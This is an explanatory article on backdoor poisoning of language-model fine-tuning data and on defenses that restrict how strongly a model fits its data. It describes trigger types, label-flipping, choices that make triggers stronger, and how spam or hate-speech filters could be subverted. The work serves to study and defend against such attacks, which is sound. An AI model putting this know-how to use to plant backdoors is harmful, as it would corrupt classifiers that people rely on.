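# Limiting how strongly a language model fits its fine-tuning data as a defense against backdoors

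## Backdoors in fine-tuning data and the settings that control fitting

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by altering a small part of the data that someone else uses to train the model. Suppose a company downloads several thousand labeled film reviews from a public site and trains a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Before uploading the reviews, the attacker inserted the meaningless string "cf" into a few hundred negative ones and changed their labels to "positive". The classifier works well on ordinary reviews, so the company's tests find nothing wrong. But when a scathing review contains "cf", the classifier labels it positive every time or nearly every time. In a spam filter or a hate-speech detector, the same trick would let the attacker's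 messages through.

Nothing went wrong in the training itself. The company wanted a model that reproduces the labels in its data, and it got one. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the goal of training on such data as a single sum to minimize:

Σ (clean samples) L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ (poisoned samples) L(f(x*; θ), y_t)

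Here, θ stands for the model's weights, and L measures how far the model's output f is from the label. A poisoned sample pairs x*, a text containing the trigger, with y_t, the attacker's target label. Ordinary training reduces the whole sum because the victim can't tell the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

The defense of limiting fitting goes back to *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumes that the attacker edits and publishes a dataset but has no control over what happens afterward. The victim picks a pretrained model, which has already learned general language from a large body of text, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the downloaded data. The victim chooses all the fine-tuning settings but doesn't know the trigger, the target label, which samples are poisoned, or whether any are.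 *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) specifies that an attacker who only releases data knows neither the victim's model nor the training process.

The other common route is weight poisoning, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025). The attacker plants the backdoor in a pretrained model, which the victim then fine-tunes, perhaps on clean data. Limiting the fine-tuning can help the attacker in this case, since *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that such backdoors survive better when the victim trains only a few parameters.

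### Triggers and labels

Researchers test defenses mostly against four kinds of trigger. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates three of them on the sentence "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match". A word trigger is a rare token, such as "bb" or "cf", inserted somewhere in the text. A sentence trigger is a fixed phrase, such as "no cross, no crown", added to the end. Neither fits the surrounding text, so a person who read through the data would probably notice.

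A syntactic trigger is a grammatical template rather than inserted text. The attacker uses a paraphrasing network to rewrite a sentence to fit the template. The template in *Hidden Killer* is a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, so the tennis sentence becomes "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited". The team chose it from the network's twenty templates because it was the rarest in their training data, so few clean samples would contain it and weaken the backdoor. Later experiments used the same template, including those in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025).

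A style trigger is an even looser pattern. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a style-transfer model to rewrite sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. Their example of the Bible style turns "This is an infuriating film" into "How dreadful this movie is". They chose the style that the victim model could most easily distinguish from the original text. They also added a second training objective, recognizing poisoned samples. An attacker who only publishes a dataset cannot add a training objective, so the success rates reported for the original style attack were achieved by a stronger adversary than the one Zhu and colleagues had in mind.

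The attacker also has to decide whether to change the labels. The "cf" example changes them, which makes it flipped-label poisoning (Cui and colleagues write "dirty label"). Anyone who opens a poisoned entry can see a hostile review marked positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds "cf" only to reviews that are already positive and leaves the labels alone, so every entry is correct. The model then learns a weaker link between "cf" and the positive label, because it can predict the label from the rest of the review. On BERT, a widely used pretrained model, Cui and colleagues found clean-label attacks less effective than flipped-label attacks.

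The amount of poison can be expressed as a poisoning ratio, which is the poisoned samples' share of the training set, or as a poison count, which is their absolute number. SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews used in most of these experiments, has 6,920 training sentences, so a ratio of 10% means a count of 692. Not everyone computes the percentage on the same base. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), whose tests still use the word, sentence and syntactic triggers, poisons 10% of the samples outside the target class, or only about 5% of all samples in an evenly split two-class dataset.

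### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, testers count only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. If the target is "positive", for example, a positive review classified as positive doesn't show that the trigger worked. *Hidden Killer* reports that when 20% of SST-2 was poisoned with rare words, BERT's ASR reached 100% while its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.9%. A victim would hardly notice this drop, because they have no unpoisoned model to compare with. They also can't measure ASR, because that requires the trigger.

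Even a model that never saw a poisoned sample has an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, because it misclassifies some negative reviews, and with only two classes every such error counts as a success for an attacker whose target is "positive". Paraphrased triggers raise this baseline considerably, and Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. Some rewritten text is so unlike the training data that the model misclassifies it for that reason alone. In a test set restyled as poetry, Shen and colleagues placed 21.1% of the samples in this category. Other rewrites change the meaning. For example, one restyled sentence with the target label "positive" reads "this is the great work of polanski", which an accurate classifier should label positive whether or not it has a backdoor.

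The size of the effect depends heavily on the trigger. These are ASRs for BERT on SST-2, in percent:

| Trigger | Model trained on poisoned data (Cui and colleagues) | Clean model (Cui and colleagues) | Clean model (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 15.4 | – |
| Syntactic | 86.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Style | 77.3 | 29.0 | 79.5 to 85.3 |

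The two groups' results are fairly close for word and syntactic triggers but far apart for style triggers. One plausible cause is the test text, because the style-transfer model produces different paraphrases with different random seeds, and a batch with more distorted meanings would raise the clean model's ASR. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's ASR from the poisoned model's on the same test set. This reduces the syntactic trigger's 98.2% to 72.7 points, still a strong backdoor, and the Bible style's 94.7% to 14.7 points, which leaves little for a defense to remove.

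So a low ASR has to be compared with the floor for the same trigger and dataset. A defense that lowers the syntactic ASR on SST-2 to 32% may have removed the backdoor entirely, whereas a word-trigger ASR of 32% would mean that a fair part of it survives. On AG News, where the model sorts news items into four topics, Cui and colleagues measured floors of about 5% or less for all four triggers.

### How fine-tuning moves a model

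Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and nudges them many times over. The training program runs a handful of samples, the batch, through the model and measures the error. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

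Each such update is a step, and the learning rate scales its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. With SST-2 and batches of 32, an epoch takes 217 steps. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, each batch contains about three poisoned samples on average, and every poisoned sample appears once per epoch. Most practitioners use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, but the learning rate still scales the size of the step. The *Hidden Killer* experiments used Adam for three epochs, with a learning rate that began at 0.00002 and declined steadily. Halving the learning rate or the number of epochs reduces how far the weights can move, though the two are only roughly interchangeable.

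Fine-tuning also requires choosing which weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. RoBERTa-base, the language model Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiments, has 125 million. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of added or selected parameters and keeps the rest frozen. Adapters are small layers added to each block of the network, usually with a narrow middle to limit the number of parameters. Prefix-tuning leaves the layers unchanged and trains a few vectors that the model processes before the real text, which take up some of the available input length.

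LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, learns a correction to weight matrices that the model already has:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is the frozen pretrained matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the correction. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts out exactly as pretrained.

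LoRA needs fewer parameters because B and A are thin. A typical matrix in a model of RoBERTa-base's size is 768 × 768, or 589,824 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives LoRA's parameter count for such a matrix as r × (rows + columns), which at rank 8 is 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288, about 2% of the full matrix. The low rank also limits what LoRA can learn, because its correction can shift the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions out of 768.

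However, rank does not limit how far the output shifts along those eight directions, which depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and α. Hu and colleagues note that changing α is roughly the same as changing the learning rate when training with Adam, if the initialization is scaled appropriately. Two LoRA runs with the same rank and learning rate can therefore fit their data to quite different degrees if α differs, so saying only that a run used LoRA is a poor description of how restrained the training was.

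Ordinary tasks seem to need far fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning uses. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, which trained 125 million. A victim who cares only about the main task can therefore train far fewer parameters without lowering the model's average score on that benchmark.

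### Restraining the training

Many defenses against poisoned data try to detect the poison. ONION, for example, deletes words that make a sentence improbable, so it can remove a stray "cf" but not a fluent paraphrase. When Cui and colleagues used it to clean SST-2 before training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 29.9% for the word trigger but was still 89.3% for the syntactic trigger. Their own filter first trains a model on the suspect data, then discards samples whose internal representations cluster apart from the rest. It reduced the syntactic trigger's ASR to 45.6%, but the victim has to train twice and rely on the clustering to separate out the poison.

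Limiting the fit is a different kind of defense, in which the victim leaves the poisoned examples in the data but restricts training so that the model learns the task without learning the trigger. Zhu and colleagues call the stage of training at which this is possible moderate fitting. The victim has to limit the fitting capacity, which is how far, and in how many directions, fine-tuning can move the model from its pretrained state. Zhu and colleagues proposed doing this with fewer trainable directions, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate, and later work added bounds on the gradients.

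## Whether a model learns the task or the trigger first

Limiting the fit protects the victim only if the model learns the task before the trigger. For example, if the task is to classify reviews as good or bad, and the model has learned mostly that difference when training stops early, the victim gets a usable classifier without a backdoor. If the model learns the trigger first, stopping early lowers accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place.

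Zhu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model learns from poisoned data in two stages, in a strict order. In the moderate-fitting stage, it mainly learns the features of the main task, which most samples share. In the overfitting stage, it also learns the trigger, which only the poisoned samples contain. However, other groups have reported that models learn triggers faster than tasks, and one of them used a pretrained language model and the same film reviews as Zhu and colleagues.

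### Common patterns before exceptions

The two-stage account grew out of research on noisy data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2017) compared how image classifiers learn from real data and from noise. The networks first learned simple patterns that many examples share, then memorized individual examples. Regularization, meaning techniques that restrain fitting, could hinder memorization while the networks still learned from real data. Moderate fitting relies on the same selective effect to hinder learning of the trigger while the model still learns the task.

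Theory offers a reason for this order in deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only multiply and add. As *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts, these networks learn the strongest correlations between input and output first and the noisy ones late in training. A correlation is stronger when more samples show the feature and when the feature is more pronounced in each of them. A trigger is rare, which slows its learning, but an attacker can try to compensate by choosing a pronounced one.

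Zhu and colleagues were motivated by *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021), which found a similar order in BERT. Tänzer and colleagues trained BERT to find and classify names in text, with up to half of the training labels randomly shuffled. Training fell into three phases. In the fitting phase, scores on the training and validation data rose quickly. In the settling phase, both scores stayed flat for several epochs, and BERT ignored the wrong labels almost completely. Even with 30% noise, its validation performance in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. In the memorization phase, the training score rose again while the validation score fell, because BERT was learning the wrong labels one by one.

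Poisoned samples all contain the attacker's trigger and carry the same label, so a network can fit them all with a single rule. Random label errors have nothing in common, so the network has to memorize each one separately. A victim therefore can't assume that stopping anywhere in the settling phase is safe, as it would be if triggers behaved like wrong labels.

A second experiment by Tänzer and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They removed most of the sentences containing one category of name and measured how many examples BERT needed to learn that category. BERT began to predict it at about 25 examples, or almost 50 on a biomedical dataset, and in the first case its performance leveled off at around 100. An attacker who poisons 10% of SST-2 supplies 692 examples of the trigger, so the label-noise results probably overstate how long BERT would take to learn a consistent trigger,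 though they do make it plausible that BERT learns the task first.

### Training curves on poisoned reviews

To look for the two stages directly, Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with word triggers and measured clean accuracy and ASR at regular intervals. They compared two bottleneck dimensions, 256 and 1. The bottleneck dimension is the width of a narrow layer in a small network that generates all the trainable parameters together, so 256 leaves ample fitting capacity and 1 leaves very little.

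At 256, accuracy rose earlier than the attack success rate (ASR), and both ended high. At 1, both fluctuated for a while, then accuracy rose and ASR stayed low.

The team also mapped the model's internal features with t-SNE, which places samples with similar representations close together on a plane. The maps contained positive reviews, negative reviews, and the same negative reviews with a trigger added. Early in the run at 256, the positive and negative reviews formed separate groups, and the triggered reviews lay among the negative ones, so the trigger was making almost no difference to the model. By the end, the triggered reviews had moved away from the negative ones and formed four clusters, one for each trigger word ("cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq").

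In the run at 1, the early map showed no clear groups, and the late map resembled the early map from the run at 256. The restrained model seems to have ended in a state that the other model passed through. This is the best direct evidence for the two-stage account, although it comes from one dataset and from word triggers, which Zhu and colleagues found the easiest kind to suppress. They also report the same learning order when the rare material is harmless, using a dataset that mixes SST-2 with a few news items.

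ASR can miss the early stages of learning the trigger, because a triggered review counts toward it only once the trigger outweighs the review's own sentiment. The model could give "cf" a steadily growing positive weight for hundreds of steps while still labeling every triggered review negative. The ASR curve does show when the backdoor starts to work, which is what the victim cares about.

### Faster learning of triggers in images

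Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured the training loss instead and found the opposite order. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, trained an image classifier on it, and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In the first few epochs, the loss dropped much faster on poisoned images than on clean images for all nine attacks. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It dropped faster with stronger attacks and higher poisoning ratios.

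Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficult examples in every clean dataset, which take many epochs to fit, whereas the attacker explicitly links every poisoned image to a label. They consider this a basic weakness of backdoors, because an attack with a hard-to-learn trigger would fail or need far more poison, which is easier to notice. They mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training, but point out that it tested only BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a small patch on the image. However, BadNets was also among their own nine attacks, and the loss on its poisoned images fell faster there too.

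The team based a defense on this early drop in loss. It trains the model for 20 epochs with a modified loss that stops clean samples from being fitted too closely, picks out the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, and then trains the model to unlearn them. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. The defense could hardly have worked so well if most of the samples it picked out had been clean.

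The result does not seem to be limited to images. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found evidence for it in BERT trained on poisoned SST-2, in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*.

### The frequency of a mapping

Wu and colleagues treat the model as a mapping from a text's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words, to a score for each label. The frequency of the mapping describes how abruptly the scores change as the embeddings change, not how often a pattern occurs in the data. The mapping is smooth and has a low frequency if similar texts always receive similar scores, but it has high-frequency components if the scores flip between nearly identical texts. Judging sentiment requires some high-frequency components, because "a good film" and "hardly a good film" differ by one word and need opposite labels.

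Neural networks tend to fit the smoother, low-frequency parts of a mapping before the high-frequency parts, a pattern called the frequency principle. If the trigger mapping is smoother than the task mapping, the principle predicts the model will learn the trigger first.

An exact Fourier transform is impractical for inputs with thousands of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues approximate it by smoothing. For each sample i, they replace the model's output y_i with a weighted average of the outputs for all samples:

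y_i(low) = Σ_j G_ij y_j / Σ_j G_ij, where G_ij = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖² / 2δ)

Here, e_i stands for the embeddings of sample i, joined into one long vector. Samples with similar embeddings get large weights and distant ones get almost none, with δ (set to 4) controlling how far the averaging reaches. What survives the averaging is the low-frequency part, and the remainder, y_i − y_i(low), is the high-frequency part. The low-frequency ratio compares the size of the smoothed outputs with the size of the original ones:

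LFR = ‖y(low)‖ / ‖y‖

For example, if two neighboring texts have equal weights and both score +1, the average is +1 and the ratio is 1. If one scores +1 and the other −1, the average and the ratio are both 0.

The team trained BERT on SST-2 with rare words as triggers and again with the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" as the trigger. They computed the ratio separately for clean and triggered samples. The ratio for triggered samples stayed near 1 throughout training, higher than for clean samples. The high-frequency share of the clean mapping grew during training, while the trigger mapping's share was typically about a hundredth as large.

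A ratio near 1 mostly reflects how the attack works. The attacker gives every triggered sample the same label, so the correct mapping on those samples alone is constant and has no high-frequency part. Looking at triggered samples separately also leaves out the hardest part of learning a backdoor. The model has to give a scathing review one label and the same review with "cf" the other, although the two differ by a single word. By the team's definition, this is an abrupt change, much like the one that "hardly" produces.

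The stronger evidence is how quickly the model's outputs approached the labels. Wu and colleagues measured the relative error between the low-frequency parts of the outputs y and the labels t, ‖y(low) − t(low)‖ / ‖t(low)‖. This error fell gradually on clean samples, but on triggered samples it fluctuated at first and then fell rapidly to a small value. Wu and colleagues conclude that the trigger mapping converges significantly faster, and they designed a defense, MuScleLoRA, to help the model learn the clean mapping sooner.

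"Faster" can mean that learning starts earlier or that it takes less time once it has started. An initial fluctuation followed by a steep fall fits the second meaning at least as well. It is also compatible with Zhu and colleagues' curves, in which accuracy rises first and attack success rate catches up. The two groups disagree about the first few hundred steps, but by less than their summaries suggest.

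### Where in the network the trigger is easy to learn

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, found evidence for both orders in the same model. They froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the output of one layer at a time. The data were SST-2 reviews, 5% of them poisoned with the word "bb" or with the Bible style. Probes on the lower layers fitted the poisoned samples very early but did poorly on sentiment. With the word trigger, the probes on layers 1 and 4 had overfitted the poisoned samples after 300 steps, less than one and a half epochs. Lower layers mainly represent words, phrases and syntax, which is enough to recognize a trigger, whereas the meaning of a whole review emerges in the higher layers.

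The team used such a probe as a "honeypot" that learns the trigger, so that the main classifier can give less weight to samples that the probe classifies easily. They also tested how long to train the honeypot beforehand, which gives another estimate of when it learns the trigger. On SST-2, the defense failed after 200 steps of this training, with an ASR of 100%. After 400 steps, the ASR was 8.6%. So even a classifier placed where triggers are easiest to recognize needed about one to two epochs to learn the trigger.

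Tang and colleagues report that the full pretrained model learns the task before the trigger, the same order that Zhu and colleagues found. They tried Li and colleagues' defense on RoBERTa and examined the 1% of samples that it isolated for their low loss. If the model had learned the trigger first, most of these samples would have been poisoned. The table gives the percentage that were. The threshold is the level near which the defense is meant to keep each sample's loss.

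| Samples isolated after | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 epochs | 11.7 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| 10 epochs | 13.5 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

The team normally poisoned 5% of the training data, so a random selection of samples would be about 5% poisoned. After one epoch, the samples that RoBERTa fitted best were no more likely than average to be poisoned, and at the lowest threshold they were less likely. Poisoned samples became overrepresented among them only later. The approach had worked well on images, but on RoBERTa the defense failed, leaving attack success rates of 67% to 91%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the top layers of a pretrained language model already hold so much information about meaning that the task is easier to learn than the trigger.

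*Backdoor Token Unlearning*, by Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), supports the same conclusion, although its main finding at first seems to support the opposite one. The team poisoned 10% of SST-2, then trained all of BERT's weights in one run and only its word embeddings in another. Word embeddings are the numbers that represent each word in the network's first layer. The team then measured how far the embeddings had moved from their pretrained values. For all four kinds of trigger, the embeddings of trigger tokens moved further than those of ordinary tokens. Style and syntactic triggers have no fixed words, so for these the team counted conjunctions and punctuation marks as the trigger tokens.

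A likely reason is that an ordinary word appears in both positive and negative reviews, so its updates partly cancel out, while a trigger word is always updated toward the same label. To check whether repetition alone could explain the effect, Jiang and colleagues compared trigger tokens with ordinary tokens that occurred equally often, and found that the trigger tokens still moved much further.

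With the word trigger, the gap was almost 0.1 when only the embeddings were trainable and about 0.01 when all the weights were. How far parameters move doesn't show what the model learned first, and Jiang and colleagues did not track when the backdoor began to work. Still, their result fits the honeypot experiments. If a victim trained only the bottom layers of the network, where sentiment is hard to learn and triggers are easy, the model would have few trainable parameters but could still learn the trigger more easily than the task. The number of trainable parameters is therefore not enough to judge fitting capacity.

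### An illustration with two features

A small calculation illustrates how a classifier can learn either the task or the trigger first, though it does not model BERT. Suppose a classifier has only two inputs. The task feature is +a for a positive review and −a for a negative one. The trigger feature is b if the review contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker has added the trigger to some negative reviews and changed their labels to "positive". These poisoned reviews make up a share p of the training set. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a logit, and it predicts "positive" if the logit is above zero.

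Training uses the logistic loss and starts with both weights at zero. The model then gives each label a probability of one half, so every sample pulls on the weights with the same strength, ½ times the size of the feature. For the task weight, the clean samples, a share of 1 − p, pull in the right direction and the poisoned ones pull in the wrong direction, because their labels contradict their sentiment. The net pull is a(1 − 2p)/2. Only poisoned samples pull on the trigger weight, with a total of bp/2. Each feature's contribution to the logit is its weight times its size, so at the start the contributions grow at these rates:

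task: a²(1 − 2p)/2

trigger: b²p/2

With p = 0.1 and features of equal size, the task's rate is 0.4a² and the trigger's is 0.05a², so the trigger grows 8 times more slowly. If the trigger feature is three times as large as the task feature, the trigger's rate is 0.45a², slightly faster than the task's. The rates are equal when b is about 2.8a, or about 10a at a poisoning ratio of 1%. The trigger's rate is proportional to p and to the square of its feature's size, because a larger feature receives larger updates and each update then has a larger effect on the logit.

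The attack succeeds on a negative review once the trigger's contribution exceeds the task's. With b = 3a, this happens from the first steps. With b = a, it takes much longer, and the model learns in two stages, first the task and then the trigger. If a = 1 and time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the trigger's contribution overtakes the task's at a time of about 40. The task's contribution reaches half of that level by a time of about 5 or 6. The trigger catches up because the gradients from the clean samples shrink as the model fits them, while those from the poisoned samples, which the model still misclassifies, stay large. A victim who stopped training at a time of 10 or 20 would have an accurate classifier with no working backdoor.

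The example also helps explain why different measures give different orders. With b = a, the loss on poisoned samples first rises from 0.69 to about 1.3, because the model is learning the sentiment that their labels contradict. That loss would fall faster than the loss on clean samples from the start, as Li and colleagues observed in images, only if b were more than 4 times a. This condition is stricter than the one for a working backdoor. With b between about 2.8 and 4 times a, the trigger would override the task from the start, yet the loss curves would make the task look easier to learn.

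In these terms, *a* is small in Tang and colleagues' lower layers because they hold little information about sentiment. Pretraining makes *a* large in the higher layers. A network that starts from random weights has no feature for "dog" or "ship", so *a* is close to zero at first, and the network can learn even a small patch before it learns the task.

Real training differs from the example in ways that could help the attacker. A network changes its features as it learns, so a and b don't stay fixed. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam's rescaling, both weights in the example would move at nearly the same pace at first, which would remove much of the trigger's disadvantage. Adam's effect is probably weaker in a real network, where the task and the trigger share most of their weights, but the factor of 8 still isn't an estimate for RoBERTa.

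### Pretraining and the learning rate

Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile their result with Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues did not pretrain their network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, or use a low learning rate. A pretrained model can already extract ordinary features, so the original task may be easier for it to learn. To test this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10. They tried two attacks, one that adds a patch to the image and one that blends a pattern into the whole image.

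As hoped, the model learned the task before the patch trigger when trained at a learning rate of 0.0005. Clean accuracy was high in the first few epochs, while the attack success rate (ASR) was still low. Training for 5 epochs at this rate, instead of 50 epochs at 0.01, reduced ASR sharply but also lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

Neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate held back the blended trigger, even though the model, its pretraining and the learning rates were the same as before. Zhu and colleagues say this is because blending alters the whole image, while a patch alters a small part of it. In the two-feature example, the blended trigger would have a larger b. Pretraining and a low learning rate are therefore not enough to make the model learn the task first, because the order also depends on the trigger, which the attacker chooses.

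The experiment can't separate the two proposed causes either, because it differs from Li and colleagues' in architecture, pretraining and learning rate at once. Pretraining is the better supported cause. When Tänzer and colleagues repeated their label-noise experiment with a BERT that started from random weights, they found no settling phase. However, pretraining seems to help less with images. A pretrained ResNet, another image classifier, began memorizing wrong labels on CIFAR-10 immediately, whereas BERT took several epochs to start. That would leave less time between learning the task and learning the trigger in VGG16 than in RoBERTa.

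The learning rate probably changes how long each stage lasts but not which comes first. This is true in the two-feature example, where it multiplies both growth rates equally, and it may be true of VGG16. If the learning rate and the number of epochs are roughly interchangeable, one epoch at 0.01 has about the same effect as 20 epochs at 0.0005. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and ASR once per epoch, so at the higher rate the moderate-fitting stage could have begun and ended before the first measurement. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that a low rate does little by itself. Their BERT was pretrained, and the learning rate they list is 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning, yet the error on triggered samples still fell more steeply than the error on clean ones.

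## Shrinking the trainable part of the model

A pretrained model needs only a modest adjustment to sort film reviews by sentiment, so a victim might hope to limit training to little more than that. Zhu and colleagues tried this by reducing the number of directions in which training can change the model. When fewer epochs or a lower learning rate did not restrain full fine-tuning enough, they found this method somewhat more useful.

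PEFT trains only a small fraction of the parameters, yet ordinary LoRA and adapters did not defend well under normal settings in tests by Zhu and colleagues. They attribute this to the rank of the updates, which adapters and prefix-tuning don't limit and LoRA limits for each matrix separately. For example, rank-8 LoRA on two matrices in each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers learns 24 corrections, each with up to eight directions of its own, so together they can still change the model in many ways. The team therefore wanted a single limit on all the trainable parameters together.

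Research on intrinsic dimension suggested that this limit could be tight. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable values with which training still gives a satisfactory result. To measure it, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trains a short list of numbers z instead of the weights θ themselves:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here, θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and P for a fixed random matrix. If z has 1,000 entries, fine-tuning can move the model only along 1,000 random directions. BERT-base has up to 110 million parameters, but *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) reports an intrinsic dimension of 1,861 on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, meaning that training 1,861 values is enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

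### One bottleneck for all the parameters

Zhu and colleagues designed a small network that a victim can add to any PEFT method. The training program first flattens each of the method's trainable matrices into a list, so a 768 × 8 matrix becomes 6,144 numbers. It then joins the lists end to end into one long vector, V, which holds every parameter that the PEFT method would normally train. Instead of training V directly, the program trains a network whose output is V:

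V = Proj2(σ(Proj1(E)))

E is a list of trainable numbers with no connection to any text. Proj1 maps it to a much shorter list, whose length is the bottleneck dimension. The activation function σ transforms each value, and Proj2 expands the result to the length of V. The program cuts V back into matrices, puts them in the PEFT modules and runs the model on a batch. Training then updates Proj1, Proj2 and E with the resulting gradients, while the pretrained weights stay frozen.

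The team applied this network to LoRA, adapters and prefix-tuning in RoBERTa-base, with bottleneck dimensions of 256, 32, 4, 2 and 1. They trained for 10 epochs on SST-2, AG News and HSOL, a dataset for detecting hate speech and offensive language. They used a learning rate of 0.0005 for prefix-tuning on syntactic triggers and 0.0003 for everything else.

A narrower bottleneck sharply lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for all three PEFT methods with little loss of accuracy, especially with word triggers. For the adapter on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the word trigger's ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%. Even a clean BERT has an ASR of about 9% to 12% on this test, so almost none of the backdoor can have remained.

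Sentence and style triggers were harder to suppress. Zhu and colleagues tested them on SST-2 with the network applied to LoRA (all figures in percent):

| Bottleneck dimension | Sentence trigger: accuracy | Sentence trigger: ASR | Style trigger: accuracy | Style trigger: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.56 | 100.00 | 94.67 | 85.96 |
| 4 | 93.96 | 98.36 | 94.01 | 61.51 |
| 2 | 92.37 | 65.13 | 92.59 | 58.77 |
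| 1 | 92.81 | 42.21 | 91.43 | 60.86 |

At a width of 4, the adapter was too narrow to learn the word trigger, but the sentence trigger still worked almost every time. Even at a width of 1, the sentence trigger's ASR was well above the 15.4% that Cui and colleagues measured for a clean BERT. The style trigger's ASR fell by a quarter as the width shrank from 32 to 4 and then stayed at about 60%, while accuracy kept falling. The team did not report how much results varied between training runs, so the small rise from 58.77% to 60.86% may be noise.

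With a bottleneck width of 1, the syntactic trigger had an ASR of 42.11% on SST-2, and the model's accuracy was 91.98%. That ASR is probably still somewhat higher than it would be without a backdoor, since a clean BERT's was 25.5% to 32.5%. But four defenses that look for suspicious words or samples, including ONION, left the same attack with an ASR of 86% to 93%. The bottleneck therefore helps a good deal against paraphrased triggers, even though it doesn't remove the backdoor.

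### What the width of the bottleneck limits

The published equation suggests that a width of 1 is less restrictive than it sounds, because it does not limit training to a single adjustable number. The argument that follows is an interpretation of that equation, not a finding by Zhu and colleagues. It relies on their statement that they train Proj2 along with Proj1 and E, and it has not been checked against their released code, which may differ in the details.

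Suppose that Proj2 is a linear layer without a constant term, like the corresponding layer in *Different Tunes Played with Equal Skill* (2022), which also generates PEFT parameters from a few values. At a width of 1, the short list contains a single number, h, and Proj2 has one weight for each entry of V. If w is the list of those weights, then

V = h × w

Training can set w to anything. For example, if a PEFT method has three parameters and the backdoor needs V = (2, −1, 5), then with h = 0.5 the weights w = (4, −2, 10) produce exactly this V. The same calculation works for every other V as long as h isn't zero, so a network of width 1 can reach every setting that the PEFT method could reach without the network, including the backdoored ones.

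Low rank restricts LoRA because the hundreds of columns in a correction matrix must all be combinations of a few directions. V is a single column, so its rank is at most 1 and the bottleneck has no rank to reduce. The bottleneck would be a limit if the network had to produce different parameters for different texts, but E is the same for every text.

The width would also be a real limit if Proj2 stayed fixed, as P does when measuring intrinsic dimension. With w fixed, changing h could only stretch or shrink V. *Delta Tuning* (2022), a survey of PEFT methods, describes an experiment with such a limit. Researchers used 100 tasks to find a 250-dimensional subspace, then trained only 250 numbers for each task. This recovered 97% of the performance of full prompt tuning, a relative of prefix-tuning, on those tasks and 83% on 20 new ones.

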